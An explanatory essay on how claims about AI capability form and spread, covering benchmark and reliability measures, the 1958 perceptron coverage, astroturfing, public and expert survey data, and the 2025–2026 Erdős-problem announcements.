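# How contested claims about AI capability spread, persist and affect decisions

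## What counts as a capability claim, a misperception and astroturfing

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, how reliably it can do it, or how soon it will be able to. Such claims come from the companies that build the systems, from researchers and journalists, and from people who formed a view after trying a chatbot once. Few people test AI systems themselves, so a hospital deciding whether to buy one or a legislator drafting a rule relies mostly on other people's reports, which conflict. Some of the conflict comes from error and from promotion, including promotion that hides who paid for it, but much of it arises because careful people measured different things.

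### Four forms of claim

Most capability claims take one of four forms: a test score, a demonstration, a forecast or a statistic about use. Test scores dominate company launches. OpenAI, for instance, reports on its launch page *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model. Other people can try to repeat a score like this because it is based on a fixed set of tasks and a marking rule, but it covers only those tasks under those conditions.

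A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, usually on an occasion its maker chose. A forecast concerns systems that do not exist yet, and it can overestimate or underestimate them. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at the testing organisation METR revisits predictions for 2026 made on January 14. About a month later, those about software engineering already looked much too conservative. Statistics about use, such as the number of weekly users or the share of firms that have bought a tool, are only indirect evidence of capability, since people sometimes buy tools that disappoint them or ignore ones that work.

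### The perceptron in 1958

Claims can change from one form to another on their way to the public. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the perceptron, a simple learning network and an ancestor of today's neural networks, at the United States Weather Bureau. The Office of Naval Research funded the work. In *perceptron*, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) reconstruct what the reporters saw, which was probably a simulation on the bureau's IBM 704 computer. The program read punched cards, some with a square on the left and others with one on the right. After 30 or 40 examples it could tell the two kinds apart, with 97% consistency over 100 trials.

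The newspapers claimed much more. The New York Times told readers that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech, and that in principle such brains could be conscious of their existence. A second Times headline, reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, read "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The Christian Science Monitor reported that the machine needed no human training or control.

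Dobson and Mosteirin treat that last statement as a reporter's mistake, because the perceptron learned only when an operator supplied the right answers. But the phrase was Rosenblatt's own. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Later in the article he describes an experimenter forcing the correct response during training, and he concedes that without this correction the early model drifted towards giving the same answer to every input. Four years later he complained that the press had covered him like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Dobson and Mosteirin leave open who oversold the machine, but Rosenblatt's opening paragraph makes it hard to blame the newspapers alone.

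The demonstration was sound. Decades later, networks descended from the perceptron learned to recognise faces and translate speech. The problem in 1958 was that the public received the demonstration, which involved squares, and a forecast about minds as one piece of news. Researchers call it amplification when news outlets, platforms and prominent people widen a claim's audience, often changing the claim in the process.

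### Why honest people disagree about one system

Two accounts of the same AI system can conflict without anyone exaggerating, sometimes because the speakers used different versions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. On its hardest tier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Someone who gave up on Claude in January and someone who started using it that summer would be describing different models, though both would call them "Claude".

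Even a single release can cover two systems. Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards that sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the product as customers would experience it, including refusals and substitutions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the older model was used on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On GDPval-AA, another of its tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the share at 2%.

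A model's score also depends on the tools around it. OpenAI's launch chart gave GPT-6 Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* points out that Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in the chart had run under less favourable conditions. Using the adapter was reasonable, since products that people use may work the same way, but part of the gap in the chart comes from the set-up.

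### Best performance and reliability

The number of attempts can produce the widest disagreement. A system that succeeds on 26% of independent attempts at a task has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.74^10, or about 5%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate and k is the number of independent attempts. The chance that the same system succeeds all ten times is about one in 700,000. One newspaper could correctly report that AI solves the problem, and another could correctly report that AI fails at it three times in four.

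Which success rate matters depends on the job. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 34% chance of helping three customers in a row without a failure.

A high score over many attempts is also of little use unless someone can pick out the right answer. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that retries work especially well where a program checks the results, as with software tests and formal proofs. Without such a check, a correct answer may go unrecognized. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), small models attempted geometry problems. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 69%,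 but the selection method still chose a correct answer for about 38% of problems.

The 95% figure also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but tests usually mix easy tasks with impossible ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. In the extreme case, a system that always solves 26% of tasks and never solves the rest still scores 26% after ten attempts. An average of 26% could therefore mean anything from 26% to 95% after ten attempts, and only task-by-task results can show where a system falls in that range.

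In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 office tasks, such as issuing refunds and updating insurance claims. They ran each task 20 times and used software to check that the right records, and no others, had changed. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, succeeded on 52% of attempts, completing 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed almost none of them all 20 times, so its successes are heavily concentrated in tasks it completes reliably. Rankings also depend on the measure. Among the standard models, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success and second on tasks completed all 20 times. Success rates can vary even more by line of business. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded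 on 69% of attempts in retail and 8% in car insurance.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into consistency, robustness to small changes in the task or its surroundings, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on the damage a failure does). Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. They designed it to measure consistency separately from capability, so it equals 1 for a system that always succeeds and also for one that always fails, and falls to 0 at a success rate of one half. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Someone who follows test scores and someone who has to fix an agent's mistakes can therefore disagree about how much agents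 have improved over the same two years.

### Misperceptions, and a yardstick for late 2026

A misperception is a belief that conflicts with the best available measurement. The term excludes disagreements about values, such as whether schools should use AI, and forecasts that other people find far-fetched. Because measurements change quickly, a belief that was accurate in January can be a misperception by summer.

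The broadest single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale. The units mean little in themselves, but scores have risen. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161 in June 2026, as ProPakistani reported, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

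AI systems also prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used one to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the result had been certified by Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In October OpenAI posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, by Retraction Watch's count that month. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had been given about 4,000. It is therefore accurate to say both that AI solves open problems and that it fails on most of the ones it tries.

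METR measures models' software ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model should complete half the time. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. The best agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and its human times are for someone new to the project.

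Given all this, the belief that AI cannot do serious mathematics is a misperception. It is also a misperception that a system able to do a day's programming will handle routine refunds without supervision, since even the best average score in Li and colleagues' test meant failing a third of attempts.

### Astroturfing

Astroturfing is organised or paid promotion made to look like the independent opinion of ordinary people. The word is a pun on "grass roots", meaning the general public, and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome. Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) traces the pun to 1972, when the American writer Sam Smith likened newly populist politicians to AstroTurf salesmen. Most accounts credit it to Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas. In August 1985 the Washington Post quoted him as saying, about a large volume of cards and letters on tax, that a Texan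 could tell grass roots from Astro Turf and "This is generated mail." The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and produced 1.6 million pieces of mail opposing plans to tax employee benefits and the growth in value of life insurance policies. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) connects the remark to a tax on alcohol, but the 1985 report contradicts this.

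Astroturfing deceives people by hiding its sponsor. *Explaining astroturfing* (Rijo, 2026) lists what an operation needs: someone who pays, people or accounts that appear independent, and a channel through which the audience cannot see the money. A company that argues its case under its own name is lobbying or advertising, however slanted the argument. A citizens' group that raises money openly and asks its members to write to their representatives is not astroturfing either.

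Sources disagree about what counts as astroturfing. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* notes that what one person calls astroturf, another may consider real grassroots support. A Campaigns & Elections definition quoted by CoalSwarm includes campaigns that recruit real but uninformed people, whereas Merriam-Webster's *astroturfing* requires a concealed group in control. In the case of Bentsen's mail, if policyholders signed the letters and meant them, the insurers had paid to collect an opinion that some people really held. Concealment is a more workable test than sincerity, because investigators can establish who paid and whether the audience knew, but can rarely establish how sincere a letter-writer was.

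A front group is an organisation that presents itself as a civic group while an interested party funds or directs it. A sockpuppet is an account run under an invented identity. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift public debate while concealing who is behind it, and it may use both front groups and sockpuppets.

None of these terms implies that the message is false. A paid post that hides its sponsor is astroturfing even if it quotes a correct test score. Its readers may end up better informed about the system but misled about who is recommending it. An unpaid enthusiast who misreads the same score spreads a misperception without astroturfing. Most of the covert campaigns about AI that investigators have documented concern regulation, rivals or data centres, so proof that a campaign existed does not show that it changed anyone's beliefs about what AI can do.

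## What the public thinks AI can do, and why views differ so much

Most of the many surveys about AI measure whether people welcome it rather than what they believe it can do. In a typical comparison, from the public-opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of US adults. The gap was about as wide for the economy (69% against 21%) and slightly narrower for medical care (84% against 44%). Only 11% of experts and 9% of adults expected a positive impact on elections.

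The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, collected these answers in 2024, surveying 5,410 adults from August 12 to 18 and 1,013 experts from August 14 to October 31. The answers are more than two years old, and the respondents knew only systems much weaker than today's.

### Attitudes and beliefs about capability

People who expect AI to be bad for working life may think it works badly, or that it works well enough to replace people. Pew's question about jobs does not distinguish between these views. Answers to another Pew question suggest that many people had replacement in mind, since 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years and only 5% expected more. Among experts, 39% expected fewer and 19% more. Employers do sometimes replace staff with something worse, but the adults' pessimism would still be odd if they thought AI was useless.

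Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck-driving jobs, with 62% of experts and 33% of adults expecting AI to reduce their number. The answer depends heavily on whether self-driving trucks will work, so it is closer to a belief about capability, and on this question the experts expected more of AI than the public did.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that researchers often blur the distinction too, using "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The review defines a perception as an interpretation of what AI does in society, an attitude as a judgement of it, and acceptance as willingness to use it. A nurse could believe that a diagnostic program is accurate, dislike it, and use it anyway.

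Many Americans use AI chatbots without expecting AI to benefit society. Pew's newest survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. Adults under 30 used AI more than older people but were also more likely to expect harm. While 2% of all adults thought AI was advancing too slowly, about two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly, and that larger group presumably believes AI is becoming more capable.

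The word "AI" also means different things to different respondents. When Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. They came closest to asking about capability when they asked people who never use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten cited lack of interest as a major reason. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, and less than a third cited not knowing how to use one.

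*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) did ask users to rate the systems' ability, and reports that 49% of Americans who use large language models (the systems behind chatbots) think the models are smarter than they themselves are. Users made up 52% of adults, so this is about a quarter of the adult population. The Decoder's headline, *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, overstates the share. The result is hard to compare with any measurement, because "smarter" could refer to general knowledge, reasoning or speed.

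### What experts and the public predict

Numerical forecasts are easier to check. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) for predictions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first three rounds, with a panel of 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems described earlier, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Both forecasts were too low. They covered the benchmark's three easier tiers, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored 97.6% on the hardest one.

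Stanford HAI reports that when experts and the public disagreed in LEAP's forecasts about capability, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. But the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, which would mean about 58 pairs in 100 instead of 50. Experts also disagree widely among themselves. A quarter thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter put the share below 10%.

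One figure in Stanford HAI's *AI Index* suggests a much wider gap. In the chapter's highlights, experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The 80% is almost certainly a misprint. The median expert forecast in the original survey was 18%, and the chapter itself later gives 18%, with even the 90th percentile of expert forecasts at just over 40%. It puts the gap between experts and the public at 8.2 percentage points, but anyone who read only the highlights would think it was 70. The chapter's figure for 2027, also 18%, looks wrong too, because *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a forecasting question that quotes LEAP's results, gives 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

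The correct figure is still a forecast of use, which depends on price, habit and employers' rules as well as on what AI can do. LEAP asked its panel what a future edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, or a similar study, would estimate. The panel saw a starting value of 2% from an early version of that study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, so even present use was uncertain by a factor of four.

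For the same reason, experts are not necessarily exaggerating when their estimates of AI use exceed what people report. In June 2025, 31% of US adults told Pew that they interacted with AI several times a day or more. Stanford HAI notes that people report only the interactions they notice, and may leave out the AI inside navigation, recommendations and rankings. As a rough check, six in ten adults in the February 2026 survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they did. Only 49% said they used chatbots, so at least one adult in ten read text written by AI but did not report using chatbots.

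The public forecasts less AI progress than experts do, but still expects AI to advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a survey of economists, AI specialists, accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in capability by 2030, according to the abstract of the working paper of the same name.

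Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a more recent LEAP round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Participants forecast the longest software task, measured in a human expert's time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's usual time horizons use a less strict 50% standard. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was only about 20 minutes short of the experts'.

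The groups differed more about the longer term. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The public's average view also changed less over time. LEAP asked people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be as a technology by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

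### Tasks that might need a mind

The most detailed comparison of beliefs about particular tasks comes from a survey about consciousness. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. They asked which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. About half of each sample answered this question.

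| Task | AI researchers who think it requires subjective experience | US adults who think so |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Make a film that resonates | 30% | 51% |
| Compose evocative music | 27% | 46% |
| Act as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
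| Chat convincingly online | 21% | 31% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 19% | 27% |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 16% | 26% |
| Compose a top 40 song | 13% | 24% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

Most of the public thought four of the tasks required experience, while most researchers thought none did. Both groups distinguished commercial success from depth. Only 26% of adults thought a machine would need experience to write a bestseller, but 56% thought it would need experience to write a complex book.

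These answers are about what a task requires, so they reveal beliefs about capability only indirectly. Most people in both groups thought that AI had no subjective experience in 2024. The median probability they gave to it having such experience was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. Anyone who believes AI had none and also thinks a good therapist needs subjective experience must conclude that the AI of 2024 could not match a good therapist. But someone who thinks a task needs no subjective experience may still consider today's systems too weak for it.

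An answer that a task requires experience is out of date once a system does the task and people still think the system has no experience. This has happened most clearly with online conversation. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, note that ChatGPT reportedly passed a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a written conversation, as early as 2023, although people disagree about what that achievement means. The 31% of adults who thought convincing chat required experience must now either credit chatbots with experience or give up the requirement. AI's recent proofs in mathematics also cast doubt on the view, held by 31%, that scientific theories require experience, but this evidence is less direct because a theorem is not a theory of nature. The answers about therapists and judges are harder to check, because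 people disagree about what would count as doing either job well. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults now uses chatbots for emotional support, which shows demand but not how well chatbots provide it.

Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The email did not mention consciousness, but people willing to spend half an hour on a survey about AI may still not be typical of the field.

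### Old models, free models and coding

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, posted an explanation of why people who try chatbots reach such different conclusions about AI. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, his first point was that many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Free versions are often older or weaker than paid ones, and Karpathy thought many of these sessions took place the previous year.

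His second point was that recent progress has been uneven. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the result, as software tests do for code, but no such test exists for an essay or a piece of advice. Business customers also pay well for programming, so companies assign more staff to it. A programmer who pays for the best coding agent may therefore have watched it reorganise an entire code base in an hour, while someone who asks a free chatbot for holiday tips has noticed little change.

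The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes this part of the post, adds the example of ChatGPT's voice mode. In April 2026 it ran on a much older and weaker model, although people might assume that the AI they can talk to is the cleverest one. When users asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, which fits the generation of GPT-4o. That answer is weak evidence on its own, because chatbots can be wrong about themselves. But Karpathy also described voice mode as old and somewhat neglected, and he pointed out that videos of it fumbling simple questions were circulating on Instagram while OpenAI's best coding model was finding and exploiting security flaws.

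Karpathy based his explanation on what he saw people posting online, and he is hardly neutral. He told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to AI agents. His account also leaves out people who know the technology well and oppose it. Axios calls them "resisters", as distinct from "power users" and from "doubters", who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots. These are a journalist's categories, and no survey has measured how many people belong to each.

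To test this explanation properly, a survey would have to record which product and version people use, ask them what AI can do, and compare the answers. Existing surveys cover parts of this. In the Elon University survey behind Rainie's figures, 20% of users had access to a paid version and 4% paid for one themselves, according to The Decoder, so most users in early 2025 had seen only free versions. The survey also asked users whether the models were smarter than them, but its headline results do not compare the answers of paying and non-paying users. Epoch AI has asked workers which subscription they use most for their jobs, but analysed the answers by occupation and employer, not by beliefs about AI.

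Indirect evidence is consistent with Karpathy's account but does not prove it. According to Axios, Anthropic found in March 2026 that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. These users may have learned what the systems can do. People whose work suits AI may also have kept using it while disappointed users stopped.

### How people explain and judge what they see

Two people can also use the same chatbot and come away with different ideas of how it works. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults, weighted to represent the population (*How do people think AI works?*, 2026). When someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

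Both answers are wrong. A language model composes its reply a piece at a time, using patterns it learned in training. Some chatbots also search the web, which may explain part of the 45%, but the model still writes the answer. Misunderstanding this could lead someone to overestimate or underestimate AI. A person who imagines a database may trust an invented citation, since databases do not usually contain made-up entries, and may also assume that AI cannot solve a problem nobody has solved before. The poll did not test whether people draw these conclusions.

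Cun and colleagues studied how prior opinions affect judgement of a single piece of AI writing. They gave 129 students at a Chinese university two short passages on the lack of critical thinking among Chinese children, both taken from drafts of one student's paper. Wenxin Yiyan, a Baidu chatbot, wrote the first, which was clearly structured but dull and cited research that did not exist. The student wrote the second, which was vivid and full of familiar examples but poorly argued. The participants scored the logic of each passage from 1 to 5, explained their scores, gave their opinion of AI writing, and then guessed which passage came from AI.

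About nine in ten students guessed correctly. Just over half (54%) scored the human passage higher, about a quarter scored the AI passage higher, and the rest scored them equally. Students who preferred the human passage tended to praise its logic, mistaking smooth writing for sound argument, and to overlook the AI passage's structure. Students who preferred the AI passage took its fabricated studies for real evidence. Those who scored the passages equally more often mentioned strengths and weaknesses in both.

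Four of the six classes heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument before scoring the passages. They gave the human passage a lower average score than the other two classes did (3.78 against 4.20), while the scores for the AI passage hardly differed (3.46 and 3.56). The lecture may have made students more critical of attractive prose. However, the classes that heard it were undergraduates and the others were master's students, so level of education could also explain the difference.

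In a second study, 233 student volunteers rated the passages and answered 23 questions about AI writing. Of five attitudes, their opinion of AI's logic was most strongly associated with which passage they preferred. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about whether AI can reason affect how they perceive a text.

The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Students chose to take part, everyone read the same pair of passages, and reading the passage could have influenced students' stated opinions of AI just as easily as those opinions could have influenced the score. As labelled, the published averages also show the reverse of the stated finding, with students who preferred the AI passage having the lowest opinion of AI's logic. The labels may be in the wrong order, since the text describes the groups in a different order.

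A stronger design gives everyone the same work and changes only whether it is labelled as AI-made. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites extensive research in which people rated content lower when they were led to think that AI had made it, whatever its actual qualities. These experiments do not establish how much of the wider disagreement about AI comes from such bias, because outside the laboratory people are usually looking at different outputs as well.

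### Whether experts are a fair yardstick

Comparing the public's views with experts' views implies that the experts are right, or at least closer to right. But Giancarlo Pasquini, who worked on Pew's survey, explains in *What Do You Think About AI?* in Communications of the ACM that there is no definitive source on who counts as an AI expert. Pew chose people whose work or research relates to AI and who had written for or spoken at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, including specialists in business and ethics. This group may be inclined to view AI favorably, because many of them had careers in the field to protect and few people join a field they expect to do harm.

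In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public. They recruited the respondents, who were mostly European, through mailing lists and social media. Of the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin raise a conflict of interest here, since practitioners may gain from faster development while many other people fear for their jobs.

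People can disagree with experts about AI without misperceiving what it can do. In the same survey, 74% of the public strongly believed that AI is incapable of creativity, compared with 32% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may define creativity as producing new ideas, which AI can do by recombining what it has learned, while others take it to require intention and lived experience. Benchmarks can't settle which definition is right.

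Self-interest does not seem to explain the experts' higher forecasts of AI capability. If it did, people who work in the AI industry should expect faster progress than economists or policy researchers, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups. Superforecasters, who were selected for accuracy rather than for working on AI, mostly agreed with the experts. In the 2026 round, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and 70% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the US, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The leaders of AI companies, who have the greatest stake, predicted much faster progress than the median expert. But they also see their own unreleased models, so their confidence could come from better information as well as from self-interest.

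Expert surveys have wording problems too. The first LEAP round asked experts to predict which scenario the average panel member would say, in 2030, the world most resembled. The average expert gave "rapid progress" a 23% chance, so that figure is a prediction about other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute later revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented a question framed this way (see the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*).

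Experts may also misjudge the public. A University College London survey found that AI researchers tend to blame distrust of AI on a lack of technical knowledge. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Communications of the ACM that people understand what AI might mean for society without knowing how it works. But in her survey of 3,513 UK adults, only 18% knew that governments might use AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, while 61% had heard of large language models. A person can have sound reasons to object to such a system and still misjudge its accuracy.

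## How developers' announcements shape what people believe

When an AI developer announces a result, often only its own staff have used the model, so everyone else starts from the announcement. The claim begins as an internal result, such as a batch of solved problems, which staff compare with an older model, a rival's model or what specialists already knew. Someone then writes a post or a launch page, journalists summarise it, and outsiders check it if they can get access. Readers of a launch post can see that the company has an interest and allow for it, but they have no way to know if someone dropped a qualification along the way.

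A figure from an announcement can change within a day as it is repeated. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the total number of tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That sentence is easy to misread, and Willison (2026) reported the cost as less than $2,000 for each result, which could be up to ten times as much. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution.

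### The Erdős problems in October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, some trivial and some central to their fields. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on the website erdosproblems.com, which marks each one as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney typed it into ChatGPT, which pointed to a paper containing the answer. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

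This search was useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes it under the heading "Literature search" and explains why it is hard to do by hand. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. Searching the web for the problem's number does not help either, because older papers do not use Bloom's numbering, which began in 2024.

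eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Sellke accurately described the ten problems on X as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil's post treated the problems as unsolved when "open" was only a label on one man's website. "Found" made this worse, since a person can find a solution by proving it or by looking it up. The Decoder notes that another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, used the same ambiguous phrase while knowing what GPT-5 had done.

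Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). The Decoder quotes him as saying "misinterpretation", a milder charge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. The outside check was unusually quick because the one person who knew exactly what "open" meant on the site happened to see the claim.

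### From a correction to an outdated belief

Bloom's correction was right about those ten problems, but some commentators drew a larger lesson from it. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) argued that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines looked "ever fuzzier", and that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". That last charge fits Weil's post better than the model, because the model's output had indicated to Sawhney that there was a reference. Nobody in this episode had tested whether GPT-5 could prove something new, and its success at searching the literature was weak evidence either way.

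In autumn 2025, though, a reader who dismissed every announcement that a language model had solved an Erdős problem would usually have been right. On Christmas morning that year, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and a friend, Liam Price, believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had already settled the question, Problem 333. Barreto admitted he had made this mistake twice.

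The habit began to fail on January 4, 2026, when Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 and nobody could find an earlier proof. The mathematician Terence Tao announced this with far more care than Weil had taken. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after feedback on a first attempt, and that the site's users had needed to reconstruct what Erdős meant. He added that similar results by similar methods already existed. Most of these qualifications were in the same sentence as the claim, so the claim would have been hard to quote without them.

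Early in 2026, Scientific American still wrote that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". On May 20, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time the claim came with an outside check, a companion paper by nine mathematicians. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* quotes another, Bloom, as saying that people still play a vital role in digesting and improving such a proof.

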